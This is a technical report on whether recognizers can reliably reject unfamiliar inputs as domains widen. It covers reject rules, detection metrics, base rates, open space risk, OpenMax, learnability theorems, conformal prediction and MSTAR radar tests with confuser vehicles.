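# Does reliable rejection of unfamiliar inputs survive the move from narrow to open domains?

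## What it means to reject an unfamiliar input

A recognizer is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or radar images, into categories chosen by its designers and learned from labelled examples. An ordinary recognizer assigns every input to the category that fits best, even when the input belongs to none of them. Open-set recognition is the branch of machine learning that tries to fix this by building recognizers that name the categories they know and answer "unknown" to everything else. The problem is an old one in military target recognition, where mistaking a bus for a missile launcher can get people killed, and it also arises in face matching, medical diagnosis, driverless cars and language models. Rejection often works in a narrow test. It is much less clear whether it keeps working as the range of possible inputs grows, partly because that range can grow in several different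 ways.

### Ten vehicles and an eleventh

Suppose engineers train a recognizer on radar images of ten types of military vehicle, and in use it receives an image of an eleventh. The ten types it learned to name are its known classes, and the eleventh is an unknown class, one that appears in use but was absent from training. If the recognizer has to pick a known class, it will be wrong, because none of them is correct. The engineers want it to reject the image, which means answering "unknown" instead of naming a class.

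Adding an "unknown" category with its own training examples does not generally solve the problem. Dalitz (2009) explains in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers* that nobody can estimate how unknown things are distributed from training data that does not contain them. A recognizer given tractors and buses as examples of "unknown" learns about tractors and buses, but may not learn to reject other unfamiliar objects.

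Most designs compute a score that measures how familiar the input looks and compare it with a threshold. The recognizer names a class if the score is above the threshold and rejects the input if it is below. It can err by accepting an unknown input or by rejecting a known one. Raising the threshold reduces the first error and increases the second, and no threshold eliminates both as long as the scores of known and unknown inputs overlap. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, call the choice of threshold the critical part of every such scheme and add that the right choice depends on the environment in which the recognizer operates. This dependence causes many of the problems discussed later in this report.

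Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Open-set recognition is broader because the system must also correctly classify the inputs it accepts.

### Doubt between two classes, and belonging to neither

The idea of letting a recognizer decline is older than the worry about unknown classes. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best possible rule for declining, building on work from 1957. The reasoning is short. Let *p* be the probability of the most probable class. Naming that class is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. If a wrong name costs *E* and a rejection costs *R*, naming costs (1 − *p*) × *E* on average, so rejection is cheaper whenever

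$$p < 1 - \frac{R}{E}$$

If a wrong name is ten times as bad as a rejection, the recognizer should reject an input whenever its best guess has a probability below 0.9. Chow also showed that an engineer could in principle calculate the error rate from the reject rate. Tightening the rule slightly adds rejections only of inputs whose chance of error is right at the cut-off, so each small rise in rejections implies a known fall in errors.

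But the derivation assumes, as Dalitz points out, that the list of classes is complete and that the probabilities are known. Under that assumption, the only reason to reject an input is doubt between classes on the list. If a radar image shows a tank from an angle at which two of the ten listed vehicles look alike, the recognizer might give them probabilities of 0.50 and 0.48, and Chow's rule would correctly reject the image. If the same recognizer is shown a combine harvester, the ten probabilities must still add up to one, so all the probability goes to the ten vehicles, and it need not be spread evenly among them.

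A classifier can put most of its confidence in a single class even when the input is unfamiliar. Mahdavi and Carvalho describe how this happens in support vector machines, which separate classes with a boundary and treat distance from that boundary as confidence. An input that resembles nothing in training may lie very far from the boundary, and it then gets a wrong label with very strong confidence. Neural networks have a similar weakness. The final softmax step exponentiates one raw number per class and rescales the results to sum to one, which turns small differences into large ones. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and its average confidence in the digit it chose was 91%.

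*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguity rejection, for inputs where the recognizer cannot tell known classes apart, from novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike anything in training. If a recognizer trained on ten vehicles cannot tell which tank it is seeing, a view from another angle may settle the question, but more views will not help it classify a harvester, which is not one of the ten. Novelty is naturally scored by distance, such as the average distance from the input to its nearest training examples.

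*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to distinguish ambiguous inputs from novel ones. For each possible label, the method computes the share of examples that would be at least as strange as the new one if that label were right, and it discards labels for which the share is very small. With two classes, the input is ambiguous if both labels remain and novel if neither does. The method has a guaranteed error rate, but the guarantee assumes that new examples come from the same source as the old ones, and an unknown class violates that assumption.

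Hendrycks and Gimpel found that neural networks usually gave unfamiliar inputs lower top probabilities than familiar ones, even when both were high. A network can give noise a top probability of 91% and still give real digits a higher one, and a well-placed threshold can make use of the gap. Dalitz's claim that a plain probability score catches outliers only as a random side effect therefore seems too harsh for neural networks.

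### Kinds of unfamiliar input

The difficulty of rejecting an unknown input depends on how much it resembles the known classes. Near unknowns closely resemble them, and far unknowns plainly do not. For the ten-vehicle recognizer, another tank is near and a lake is far. In practice, the terms are used loosely. *COOkeD* (2025), which describes a detection method for images, calls a collection near if only its classes are new, and far if the general appearance of its images has changed as well. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) sort by content when the known classes are ten everyday objects and animals, so photographs of other objects are near, while digits and textures are far. For ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes, they found this too ambiguous and sorted the test sets by how much difficulty existing detectors had with them. "Near" then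 partly means "hard for detectors", so detectors are expected to do worse there. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) audited an older ImageNet test suite whose unknowns were all labeled "far" and found among them a re-encoded copy of an image from ImageNet itself.

Target recognition has different terms for unfamiliar inputs depending on their origin. Clutter is background that a sensor picks up and that may be mistaken for a target. Dudgeon and Lacoss, in their 1993 overview in the Lincoln Laboratory Journal, include grass, trees, buildings and cars, and note that clutter dominates the imagery because targets are sparse. A confuser is a real object of an unknown class that happens to resemble a target, such as a civilian truck with the proportions of a rocket launcher. A decoy is an object that somebody made or placed to be mistaken for a target, such as an inflatable tank. A confuser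 and a decoy may produce the same radar image, but the person behind the decoy can study what the recognizer accepts and build a better one.

### Measuring a detector

The two most common metrics in the literature are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of known inputs accepted against the share of unknown inputs accepted at every threshold. It equals the chance that a random known input scores as more familiar than a random unknown one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it does not give the error rate at the one a system uses. FPR95 gives the error rate at a single threshold, as the share of unknown inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known inputs.

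AUROC and FPR95 can leave different impressions of the same detector. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested a network trained on ten classes of small photographs against images from another collection. With the highest class probability as the score, AUROC was 0.953, close to the maximum of 1, but FPR95 was 34.7%, so about one in three unfamiliar images was accepted. Their improved score raised AUROC to 0.991 and cut FPR95 to 4.3%.

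*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested detectors of anomalous events in surveillance video, with the threshold set to catch 90% of the anomalous frames. Even when the training and test footage came from the same dataset, the median was 26,406 false alarms an hour, compared with 36,000 frames in an hour of video at ten frames a second.

FPR95 stands for a different quantity in some papers because they treat unknown inputs as the "positives". *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, sets the threshold to catch 95% of anomalies and reports the share of normal inputs flagged by mistake. The benchmark of Zhang and colleagues also treats unknowns as positives. FPR95 figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

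### The same detector on different traffic

Neither number depends on how common unknown inputs are, which matters to anyone who has to use the detector. Suppose a hypothetical detector's threshold accepts 95% of known inputs and 20% of unknown ones, and the detector receives 10,000 inputs.

| | 1% unknown | 50% unknown | 99% unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowns accepted | 9,405 | 4,750 | 95 |
| Knowns rejected | 495 | 250 | 5 |
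| Unknowns accepted | 20 | 1,000 | 1,980 |
| Unknowns rejected | 80 | 4,000 | 7,920 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 14% | 94% | 99.9% |
| Share of accepted inputs that are unknown | 0.2% | 17% | 95% |

The detector is the same in all three columns, with the same AUROC and an FPR95 of 20%. When unknowns are rare, it accepts only 20 of them, but just 80 of its 575 rejections are correct, and an operator who checks the rejections will soon stop doing so. When half the inputs are unknown, nearly all the rejections are correct, but 1,000 unknowns are labeled as a known class and make up 17% of everything accepted. The last column resembles a radar search over open country, where almost everything in view is not a target. There the detector finds 95 of the 100 real targets but also accepts 1,980 false ones.

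This is the base-rate fallacy, judging a test by its error rates while forgetting how common its target is. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that watch computer networks for break-ins, because break-ins are so rare among ordinary events. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) calculates that if 1% of a stream of images were AI-generated, an ensemble of detectors would be right in 13% of its alarms, while a single detector with a far lower false-positive rate would be right in 57%. Hendrycks and Gimpel, whose paper helped make AUROC standard in this field, warned in that paper that the measure is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size.

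### Six ways a domain can widen

A claim that rejection "still works in an open domain" may refer to any of the following changes, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to another.

1. More known classes. The recognizer learns a hundred vehicles where it used to know ten. Every added class is one more thing that an unknown input might resemble.
2. More kinds of unknown. The list stays at ten, but the recognizer now meets buses, cranes and farm machinery as well as the one foreign tank its designers tested. FPR95 is an average over whichever unknowns the testers collected, and it can change completely with a new collection. Scheirer and colleagues, whose work comes up below, quote a remark on this: "each negative example is negative in its own way."
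3. More variation within known classes. A tank can be hotter or colder than its surroundings, and it can turn its turret or raise its gun, as the Lincoln Laboratory Journal overview notes. Radar engineers speak of operating conditions, meaning the circumstances of a reading, such as viewing angle, vehicle configuration and surroundings. The right response to a familiar tank in an unfamiliar state is to name it. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, likewise, a blurry dog is still a dog. A detector that reacts to any change at all will reject such inputs, and the threshold that used to accept 95% of knowns may then accept far fewer.
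4. More inputs, with targets rarer. Nothing about any single image needs to change. The sensor covers more ground, and the traffic moves towards the right-hand column of the table.
5. An opponent who chooses inputs. In the invented example 20% of unknowns pass. Against an opponent that average means little, since somebody who finds out which unknowns pass can send only those.
6. No fixed list of classes at all. A language model may receive any question or task that a person can type. It can still decline, which for such models goes by the name of abstention, but there is no list to check the input against.

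Real deployments usually combine several of these. A driverless car in a new city encounters both new objects and familiar objects in new weather.

### Openness

There is a standard attempt to put a number on all this. In 2013 Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the problem its first formal definition, including a quantity called open space risk that penalizes a recognizer for claiming territory far from its training data. They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

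$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}}$$

Training classes are those that appear in training, testing classes are those that appear in the test, and target classes are those the recognizer has to identify. If all three consist of the same ten vehicles, openness is zero. Adding an eleventh vehicle to the test alone raises it to 1 − √(20/21), or about 2%. With a hundred kinds of vehicle in the test it rises to 57%, and with a thousand to 86%. The square root is used only for convenience because, according to the authors, the value would otherwise get close to 1 with only a moderate number of classes.

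Openness captures the second of the six kinds of widening, more kinds of unknown. It also depends on the number of known classes, but in a way that can mislead. When the recognizer has to identify every class it trained on, and all of them appear in the test, openness depends only on the ratio of unknown to known classes. It is about 2% both for ten known classes with one unknown and for a thousand known classes with a hundred unknown, although the second recognizer has a hundred times as many classes that an unknown could be mistaken for. If the test stays at a hundred kinds of vehicle, increasing the number of kinds in training from ten to twenty lowers openness from 57% to 42%.

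The openness formula does not measure the other kinds of widening, because it only counts classes. An unknown class that closely resembles the known ones counts as much as one that does not, and a class that appears once in a million inputs counts as much as one that makes up half of them. Openness also stays the same if every turret in the test set is rotated, or if a deliberately designed decoy replaces an object that resembles a target by chance. Scheirer and colleagues remark that for almost any unconstrained real-world problem, the number of testing classes grows quickly and openness approaches 100%. For a system that accepts any request, there is no agreed way to count the classes that the formula needs.

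## What theory can and cannot guarantee

The openness formula describes a problem but does not help an engineer build a recognizer. The 2013 paper by Scheirer and colleagues also defines open space risk, which an engineer can minimize during training. Its premise is that nobody has a good basis for assigning a class to an input far from all the training data.

### Open space risk

A recognizer turns each input into a list of numbers called features, so every input is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 wherever the recognizer accepts a point as a member of some class and 0 everywhere else. Draw a very large ball *S* around the training examples, and let *O* be the part of the ball that is far from all of them. Open space risk is then

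$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_S f(x)\,dx}$$

The ratio is the volume the recognizer accepts far from the training data, divided by the total volume it accepts. It is near 0 if the accepted region stays close to the training data and near 1 if almost all of the region lies far from it.

Minimizing this ratio alone would be easy and useless. A recognizer that accepted only tiny patches around its training images would have no open space risk, and it would also reject the next photograph of the same tank. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as minimizing a sum, where *R<sub>E</sub>* is the ordinary error on the training data and λ sets how much that error counts:

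$$\min_f \; R_O(f) + \lambda R_E(f)$$

The formula uses volume because nobody knows how unknown inputs are distributed. Volume is a weak substitute for probability, and the ratio was proposed as only one theoretical possibility. Most unknown vehicles have wheels or tracks, an engine and a hull, so they sit close to the known ones in feature space instead of spreading evenly through it. A recognizer could therefore have very low open space risk and still accept most of the unfamiliar vehicles on a road.

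Open space risk does expose a flaw in linear classifiers, which separate classes with a flat boundary. Suppose a classifier has to tell tanks from lorries by length and width, and it labels anything as a lorry if its length is more than three times its width. This rule correctly classifies a tank measuring 7 by 3.5 metres and a lorry measuring 12 by 2.5. But the lorry side of the boundary extends indefinitely, so the classifier would also label a supertanker 330 metres long and 60 wide as a lorry.

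In general, a flat boundary gives each class half of an infinite space. If the training data fill a ball of radius *r*, and the larger ball has radius *R* and the same centre, a boundary through the centre leaves a half-space with an open space risk of

$$1 - \left(\frac{r}{R}\right)^d$$

where *d* is the number of features. With two features and a larger ball ten times as wide, the risk is 99%. More features make it worse: with a hundred of them, doubling the radius is enough to bring the risk within a hair of 1.

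Scheirer and colleagues added a second boundary parallel to the first, so that the classifier accepts only the slab between them. They argue that the slab has zero risk in the limit, because its share of the surrounding ball shrinks to zero as the ball grows. But this divides the slab's volume by the whole ball's, whereas their original ratio divides accepted open space by all accepted space. By the original ratio, the slab does no better than the half-space, since it also extends infinitely and nearly all of it is far from the data. The slab is still an improvement because it accepts much less space. But to bound the accepted region in every direction, an engineer needs a score that falls with distance in every direction.

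### OpenMax

In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2016) built such a score for neural networks with OpenMax, a method that replaces the softmax step. Just before that step, a network trained on a thousand classes produces a thousand raw scores, one per class. OpenMax treats these scores as a point in a thousand-dimensional space, called the activation space.

1. For each class, average the lists of all training images that the network classified correctly. The average is a single point that represents the class.
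2. Measure how far each of those images lies from the average, and keep the largest distances. Bendale and Boult kept 20 per class.
3. Fit a Weibull curve to these distances. The curve comes from extreme-value theory, which deals with the largest values in a sample. It converts any new distance into a probability that the input is an outlier for that class.
4. For a new image, take the few classes with the highest raw scores and cut each score according to its outlier probability. Higher-ranked classes take larger cuts.
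5. Add up the cuts, and make the total the raw score of an extra class called "unknown".
6. Apply softmax to the revised list. Reject the image if "unknown" wins, or if the winning class has too low a probability.

Suppose three vehicle classes have raw scores of 10, 6 and 2. Ordinary softmax gives the leading class a probability of 98%. If the image lies far from the class averages, OpenMax might cut the leading score by 80% and the next by 50%. The scores become 2, 3 and 2, the 11 points removed go to "unknown", and the recognizer rejects the image with near certainty. If the image lies closer and the cuts are only 30% and 10%, the scores become 7, 5.4 and 2, with 3.6 for "unknown". The leading class then wins with a probability of 81%, and "unknown" gets under 3%.

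Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 images from a thousand known classes, 15,000 from classes absent from training, and 15,000 "fooling images". Fooling images are artificial patterns that networks label with high confidence although people see nothing in them. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of about 4 percentage points. It did especially well on the fooling images.

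They also proved that OpenMax limits open space risk, using theorems that Bendale and Boult had published in *Towards Open World Recognition* (2015). If a class score falls steadily with distance from the training data, then for any level of open space risk, even zero, some threshold keeps the risk at or below that level. A high enough threshold does this by shrinking the accepted region to a finite number of bounded patches around the data.

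This guarantee is much weaker than it sounds. The theorem shows that a suitable threshold exists, but Bendale and Boult warn that at the zero-risk threshold "there may be minimal or no generalization ability". They also define open space as everything outside balls of a chosen radius around the training examples, so an unknown inside one of those balls adds nothing to the risk. For OpenMax, the bound holds in activation space, where a small region may correspond to an enormous variety of images. Their theorem for carrying a bound back to the original features covers only linear transformations, and a deep network is not linear.

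Most importantly, the proof bounds the region assigned to each known class but does not rule out unknowns falling inside it, and unknowns that resemble a known class are the most likely to do so. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that if a network trained on some kinds of shark receives an image of another kind, its raw scores may not differ enough from the class average for OpenMax to reject the image. They also expect OpenMax to miss a hammerhead image that somebody has subtly altered so that the network labels it a great white.

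*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) extends a 2021 result that rules out a complete solution for any detector that reduces an input to one number. As long as different inputs can share a score, it is possible to construct an unknown source whose scores are distributed exactly like those of known inputs. The construction keeps the share of inputs at each score the same but changes which inputs make up that share. If the score were vehicle length, for example, the unknown source could be any other vehicles with the same mix of lengths. A detector that rejects 5% of known inputs would then reject 5% of these unknown inputs too, which is no better than guessing.

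Jaziri and colleagues use this to argue for measuring several statistics at once. That should help in practice, but the same construction works against any summary that maps different inputs to the same values. However, the theorem shows only that such a source is possible, not that anyone will encounter one.

### Two normal curves

Many detectors estimate how densely the training data fill the space around an input, and they reject inputs from sparse regions. Even in one dimension, a perfect estimate of this density would not be enough to determine whether an input came from a different distribution.

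*FLatS* (Lin and Gu, 2023) gives an example in which known inputs follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unknown inputs follow a much narrower one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.1. Known inputs are densest at 0, but unknown inputs are ten times as dense there. At 1, known inputs are sparser, and unknown inputs practically never occur. A detector that relies on the density of known inputs therefore treats 0 as more familiar than 1, even though an input at 0 is more likely to be unknown than an input at 1.

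If the detector accepts the 95% of known inputs with the highest density, it accepts everything between −1.96 and 1.96. This includes practically every unknown input, so FPR95 is about 100%. AUROC is about 0.06, far worse than guessing, even though the detector uses the exact density of the known inputs. Zhang and Wischik (2022) make the same argument in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* to explain why generative models of images sometimes assign higher densities to unfamiliar pictures than to familiar ones.

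The right quantity to compare is the ratio of the two densities:

$$\text{ratio}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{unknown}}(x)}{p_{\text{known}}(x)}$$

A lemma that Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 shows that, at any given rate of false rejections, no other score catches more unknowns than this ratio, so no other score has a higher AUROC. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) points out that this is true whether the unknown inputs come from a new class, a corruption of the data or a different domain.

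When the curves overlap, even the best score can't fully separate knowns from unknowns. In the example, the ratio is highest at 0, so the best detector rejects inputs near the centre. Its AUROC is 0.94, but if it has to accept 95% of knowns, it can reject only inputs between about −0.06 and 0.06, and it misses the 53% of unknowns that fall outside that range. The chance that an input is unknown also depends on the base rate. An input at 0, where the ratio is 10, has a 91% chance of being unknown if half of all inputs are unknown, but only a 9% chance if 1% are.

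The bigger difficulty is that the training data contain no information about the ratio's numerator. Suppose the unknown curve had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 instead. The best detector would then reject large positive inputs and accept those near 0, which is close to the reverse of the rule above. The training data are identical in the two cases, so an engineer could not determine from them which rule to use.

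Density can be defended as a score when unknown inputs are spread evenly over the space. The numerator of the ratio is then constant, so ranking inputs by the ratio is the same as ranking them by low density. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that density is an optimal score under this condition and argues that there are feature spaces that meet it. But someone has to find such a space without knowing what the unknown inputs will be.

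Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the space in which density is measured matters a great deal. For example, suppose the sides of some squares are evenly distributed between 1 and 2 metres. The density over side length is the same for every square, but the density over area is twice as high for the smallest square as for the largest. A detector that rejects low densities would therefore treat the same squares differently depending on which measurement the engineer recorded. The ratio of two densities avoids this problem because changing the measurement multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels out.

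Density can also be a poor guide to familiarity when there are many features. Zhang and Wischik note that a normal distribution in many dimensions is densest at its centre, yet almost all of its samples lie in a thin shell well away from the centre. With a thousand features of standard deviation 1, the shell has a radius of about 32. An input at the centre therefore has the highest possible density but resembles hardly anything in the training data.

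In practice, engineers use a stand-in for the numerator. Lin and Gu used Wikipedia text to represent unknown requests to a dialogue system. Averaged over four test collections, FPR95 fell from about 17% for the best density-based methods to 15%. On banking questions, it fell by only two points, and about 40% of unknowns still got through. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that a classifier trained to separate known inputs from sample outliers is optimal if the outliers it meets in use come from the same source as the samples. Engineers cannot check that condition in advance, as with the tractors and buses of the previous section.

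### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved a set of theorems about this difficulty. They first fix a collection of possible situations, each with a source of known inputs and a source of unknown ones. Detection is learnable if an algorithm trained only on examples of the known classes approaches the lowest achievable error in every situation in the collection as training examples accumulate.

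An impossibility theorem shows that detection of unfamiliar inputs is not learnable when the collection of situations a detector must handle includes every possible one. This differs from ordinary classification, where an algorithm can come close to the best rule in the family it chooses from without any assumptions about the source of the data.

Theory cannot guarantee near-optimal rejection when known and unknown inputs overlap. Suppose a foreign tank and a known tank look identical in 20% of their images and are easy to tell apart in the rest. A detector that accepts the ambiguous images gets 20% of the unknowns wrong, and one that rejects them gets 20% of the knowns wrong. When 10% of inputs are unknown, accepting gives an overall error of 2% and rejecting gives 18%. When 90% are unknown, the figures swap. The better choice depends on how common unknowns are, and a training set made up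 entirely of known tanks does not contain that information, so any rule learned from it will be far from the best in some situation.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that the problem also affects AUROC, even though AUROC does not depend on how common unknowns are. The best ranking of the same inputs can differ between sources of unknowns, as with the narrow and shifted curves above, and then no single ranking is best for every source.

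Fang and colleagues showed that detection can remain unlearnable even when known and unknown inputs never overlap. This is true even for families of rules simple enough to guarantee success in ordinary classification. They conjectured that detection would be learnable if such a family also contained a perfect rule for every situation. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved this with a simple family in which each rule accepts every point between 0 and 1 except one. However many familiar points an algorithm has, infinitely many points could still be the excluded one.

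More generally, any finite set of known examples is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between known and unknown. An algorithm that guards against every possible boundary must reject nearly every input outside that set, including most new examples of the known classes. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if half of all inputs are unknown, then for any algorithm there is a situation with no overlap between known and unknown inputs in which it errs at least 25% of the time on average, even though a perfect rule exists.

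Knowing something about the unknowns in advance helps. The clearest case is a guaranteed gap, where every unknown is at least some known distance from every known input. The algorithm can then draw a ball of that radius around each training example and accept only what falls inside. It will never accept an unknown, and the balls cover more of the known inputs as examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri analyzed several other assumptions. The last column of the table covers a stronger requirement than learnability, that a single number of training examples suffices in every situation.

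| Assumed in addition to no overlap | Learnable? | Is one number of examples enough for every situation? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| A gap of known width | Yes | Only if the known region has a limited size |
| Known or unknown inputs thin out gradually, with no sudden jumps in density | Yes | Only if the known region has a limited size |
| The known region is convex (no dents or holes) | No, with two or more features | No, with two or more features |
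| The known region is convex and its inputs have a density | Yes | No, with two or more features |

The gap assumption suits far unknowns, such as images of lakes given to a tank detector. But Fang and colleagues warn that some tasks with near unknowns involve real overlap between known and unknown inputs and may not be learnable, and they call a theory of near unknowns an open question. The result about gradual densities is a partial answer, since it needs no fixed gap. If the density of unknown inputs cannot rise suddenly, only a few of them can be very close to a known example, so accepting inputs within small balls around the training data remains fairly safe.

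Fang and colleagues also give a condition that is necessary and sufficient when there are only finitely many possible sources of known data and the features are bounded. A single rule must come close to the best result both on the known inputs and on every unknown source in the collection. In a wider domain, that same rule has to handle more kinds of unknown. A rule that handles lakes, buses and cranes may exist, but if the collection grows to include a foreign tank that overlaps with a known one, there may no longer be a rule that meets the condition.

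Another of their conditions is that, with a large enough neural network and no overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition because each has a limited number of pixels and each pixel has a limited number of colours. But even at 32 by 32 pixels there are about 10<sup>7398</sup> possible colour images, so a guarantee that applies only as the number of examples grows is of little practical use.

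Detectors may still work in practice despite these results. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may work because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties, such as a gap, and because tests measure average cases, whereas the theorems concern the worst case. That seems right, but it means success depends on which unfamiliar inputs a system meets. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

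### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives an operator an error rate to use in planning, which the learnability theorems do not, and it requires few assumptions. The operator sets aside some examples of the known classes, say 999, for calibration and computes a strangeness score for each. When a new input arrives, the operator scores it the same way and rejects it if it is among the 50 strangest of the 1,000.

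If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration examples, it is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has at most a 5% chance of being rejected. This holds for any strangeness score, good or bad, and any distribution of the data. The formal requirement is exchangeability, which means that the new input and the calibration examples are equally likely to appear in any order.

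Conformal prediction's guarantee covers false rejections of known inputs, but does not limit how many unknown inputs the system accepts. In the example with two normal curves, an operator who used distance from the mean as the strangeness score would reject 5% of known inputs, as planned, and accept practically every unknown one. A better score would catch more unknowns, but conformal prediction does not supply the score.

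The 5% is also an average over all known inputs. If one type of vehicle makes up only 2% of the traffic, the system could reject every image of it and still stay within the 5% limit. Calibrating each class separately fixes this but requires enough calibration examples for every class.

The guarantee also no longer holds when known inputs change. Suppose again that known inputs follow a normal curve with standard deviation 1, and that the system is calibrated to reject the 5% farthest from the mean. If a sensor then drifts so that all readings move by one standard deviation, the system will reject 17% of known inputs. If they move by two, it will reject 52%. Similarly, a system calibrated on summer images of tanks with their turrets facing forward can reject too many tanks that are in snow or have their turrets turned. Recalibrating on recent data restores the guarantee, if somebody can collect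 recent examples and confirm that they belong to the known classes.

### The arithmetic of longer lists

Adding known classes creates a problem of its own. Suppose that each class has its own test for membership and wrongly accepts a given unknown with probability 0.001. If these errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *K* classes accepts the unknown is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^K$$

The chance that an unknown input passes at least one test is 1% for ten classes and 63% for a thousand. Each test is as good as before, but there are a hundred times as many of them. To bring the chance back to 1% for a thousand classes, each test would have to be about a hundred times stricter, which would also reject more of the known inputs.

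One objection is that the errors are not independent. Bendale and Boult observed that related classes respond together in a network's raw scores. An image of a shark, for example, also raises the scores for whales and large fish, but not for dogs or baseballs. If an unknown input wrongly passes the test for one class, it will probably pass the tests for similar classes too. These extra errors do no further harm because the system has already accepted the input. The total error rate therefore depends heavily on how much the errors coincide.

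| Known classes | Errors always coincide | Errors are independent | Errors never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 100% |

Real systems fall somewhere in between. If a thousand classes formed 50 families, with errors that always coincided within a family and were independent between families, the total error rate would be about 5%.

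Correlation is less reassuring for near unknowns, because the errors behind an average of 0.001 can be concentrated in a few classes. Suppose an unfamiliar shark has a 20% chance of passing the test for each of five known sharks and no chance of passing the other 995 tests. The average over all thousand classes is still 0.001, but the system accepts the shark at least 20% of the time, and 67% of the time if the five errors are independent.

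A stronger objection is that the error rate per class need not stay fixed as the list grows. A network can distinguish ten vehicles by crude features such as overall size, but it needs finer ones, such as the spacing of wheels or the shape of a turret, to distinguish a thousand. These finer features may also separate the known vehicles from an unfamiliar one. A longer list also includes some vehicles that were previously unknown. If errors are independent, better features would have to cut the error per class about a hundredfold to offset the growth from ten classes to a thousand. If errors are heavily correlated, a much smaller improvement would be enough. Only measurements on real collections of images can show which case is closer to what happens in practice.

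## Radar tests with unknown vehicles and background clutter

Engineers who build military target recognizers have made such measurements since the 1990s. Most of their published tests use radar images, and a large share of those use the same few vehicles.

### How radar images a vehicle

A synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes received at many points along the flight path into an image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. It works at night and through cloud.

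Radar images don't look much like photographs. Corners where metal surfaces meet send a strong echo straight back and appear as bright points, while tall objects cast a dark radar shadow behind them. The pattern of bright points changes when the vehicle turns a few degrees, so a recognizer needs examples from every side. The pattern also depends on the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar points down.

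Resolution also matters a great deal. A 7 by 3.5 metre tank covers about 270 cells at 0.3 m resolution but only about 25 at 1 m.

### The Lincoln Laboratory trial

The most informative early test comes from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre. Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997), in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, described a system that searches radar images for military vehicles and passes the candidates to human analysts. It has three main stages:

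1. The detector marks objects that are much brighter than their surroundings and cuts out a small image around each.
2. The discriminator measures features of each object, such as its diameter and its share of bright pixels. It discards objects whose features are too far from those of the training vehicles.
3. The template classifier compares what is left with stored reference images. Each known vehicle has 72 templates, one for every 5 degrees of rotation. The classifier computes the mean squared difference between the new image and each template, then names the vehicle with the closest match or answers "unknown".

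The images came from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. In autumn 1995, a radar aircraft imaged 18 vehicles from all sides at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama. Novak and colleagues built templates from ten of them, each of a different type. Six of the other eight were further examples of three of those types: the T72 tank and the BMP2 and M2 infantry vehicles. The last two, the HMMWV (a light utility vehicle) and the M35 (a cargo truck), were confusers, for which the correct answer was "unknown".

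| Resolution | Confuser images rejected (of 499) | HMMWV rejected (of 244) | M35 rejected (of 255) | Known types accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 438 (88%) | 187 (77%) | 251 (98%) | 96% |
| 0.5 m | 303 (61%) | 61 (25%) | 242 (95%) | 97% |
| 1.0 m | 197 (39%) | 22 (9%) | 175 (69%) | 95% |

The last column counts an image as accepted if the classifier gave it any known label, even a wrong one. The acceptance rate in that column stays close to 95%, so the share of confusers accepted is roughly the FPR95. That share was 12% at 0.3 m, 39% at 0.5 m and 61% at 1.0 m.

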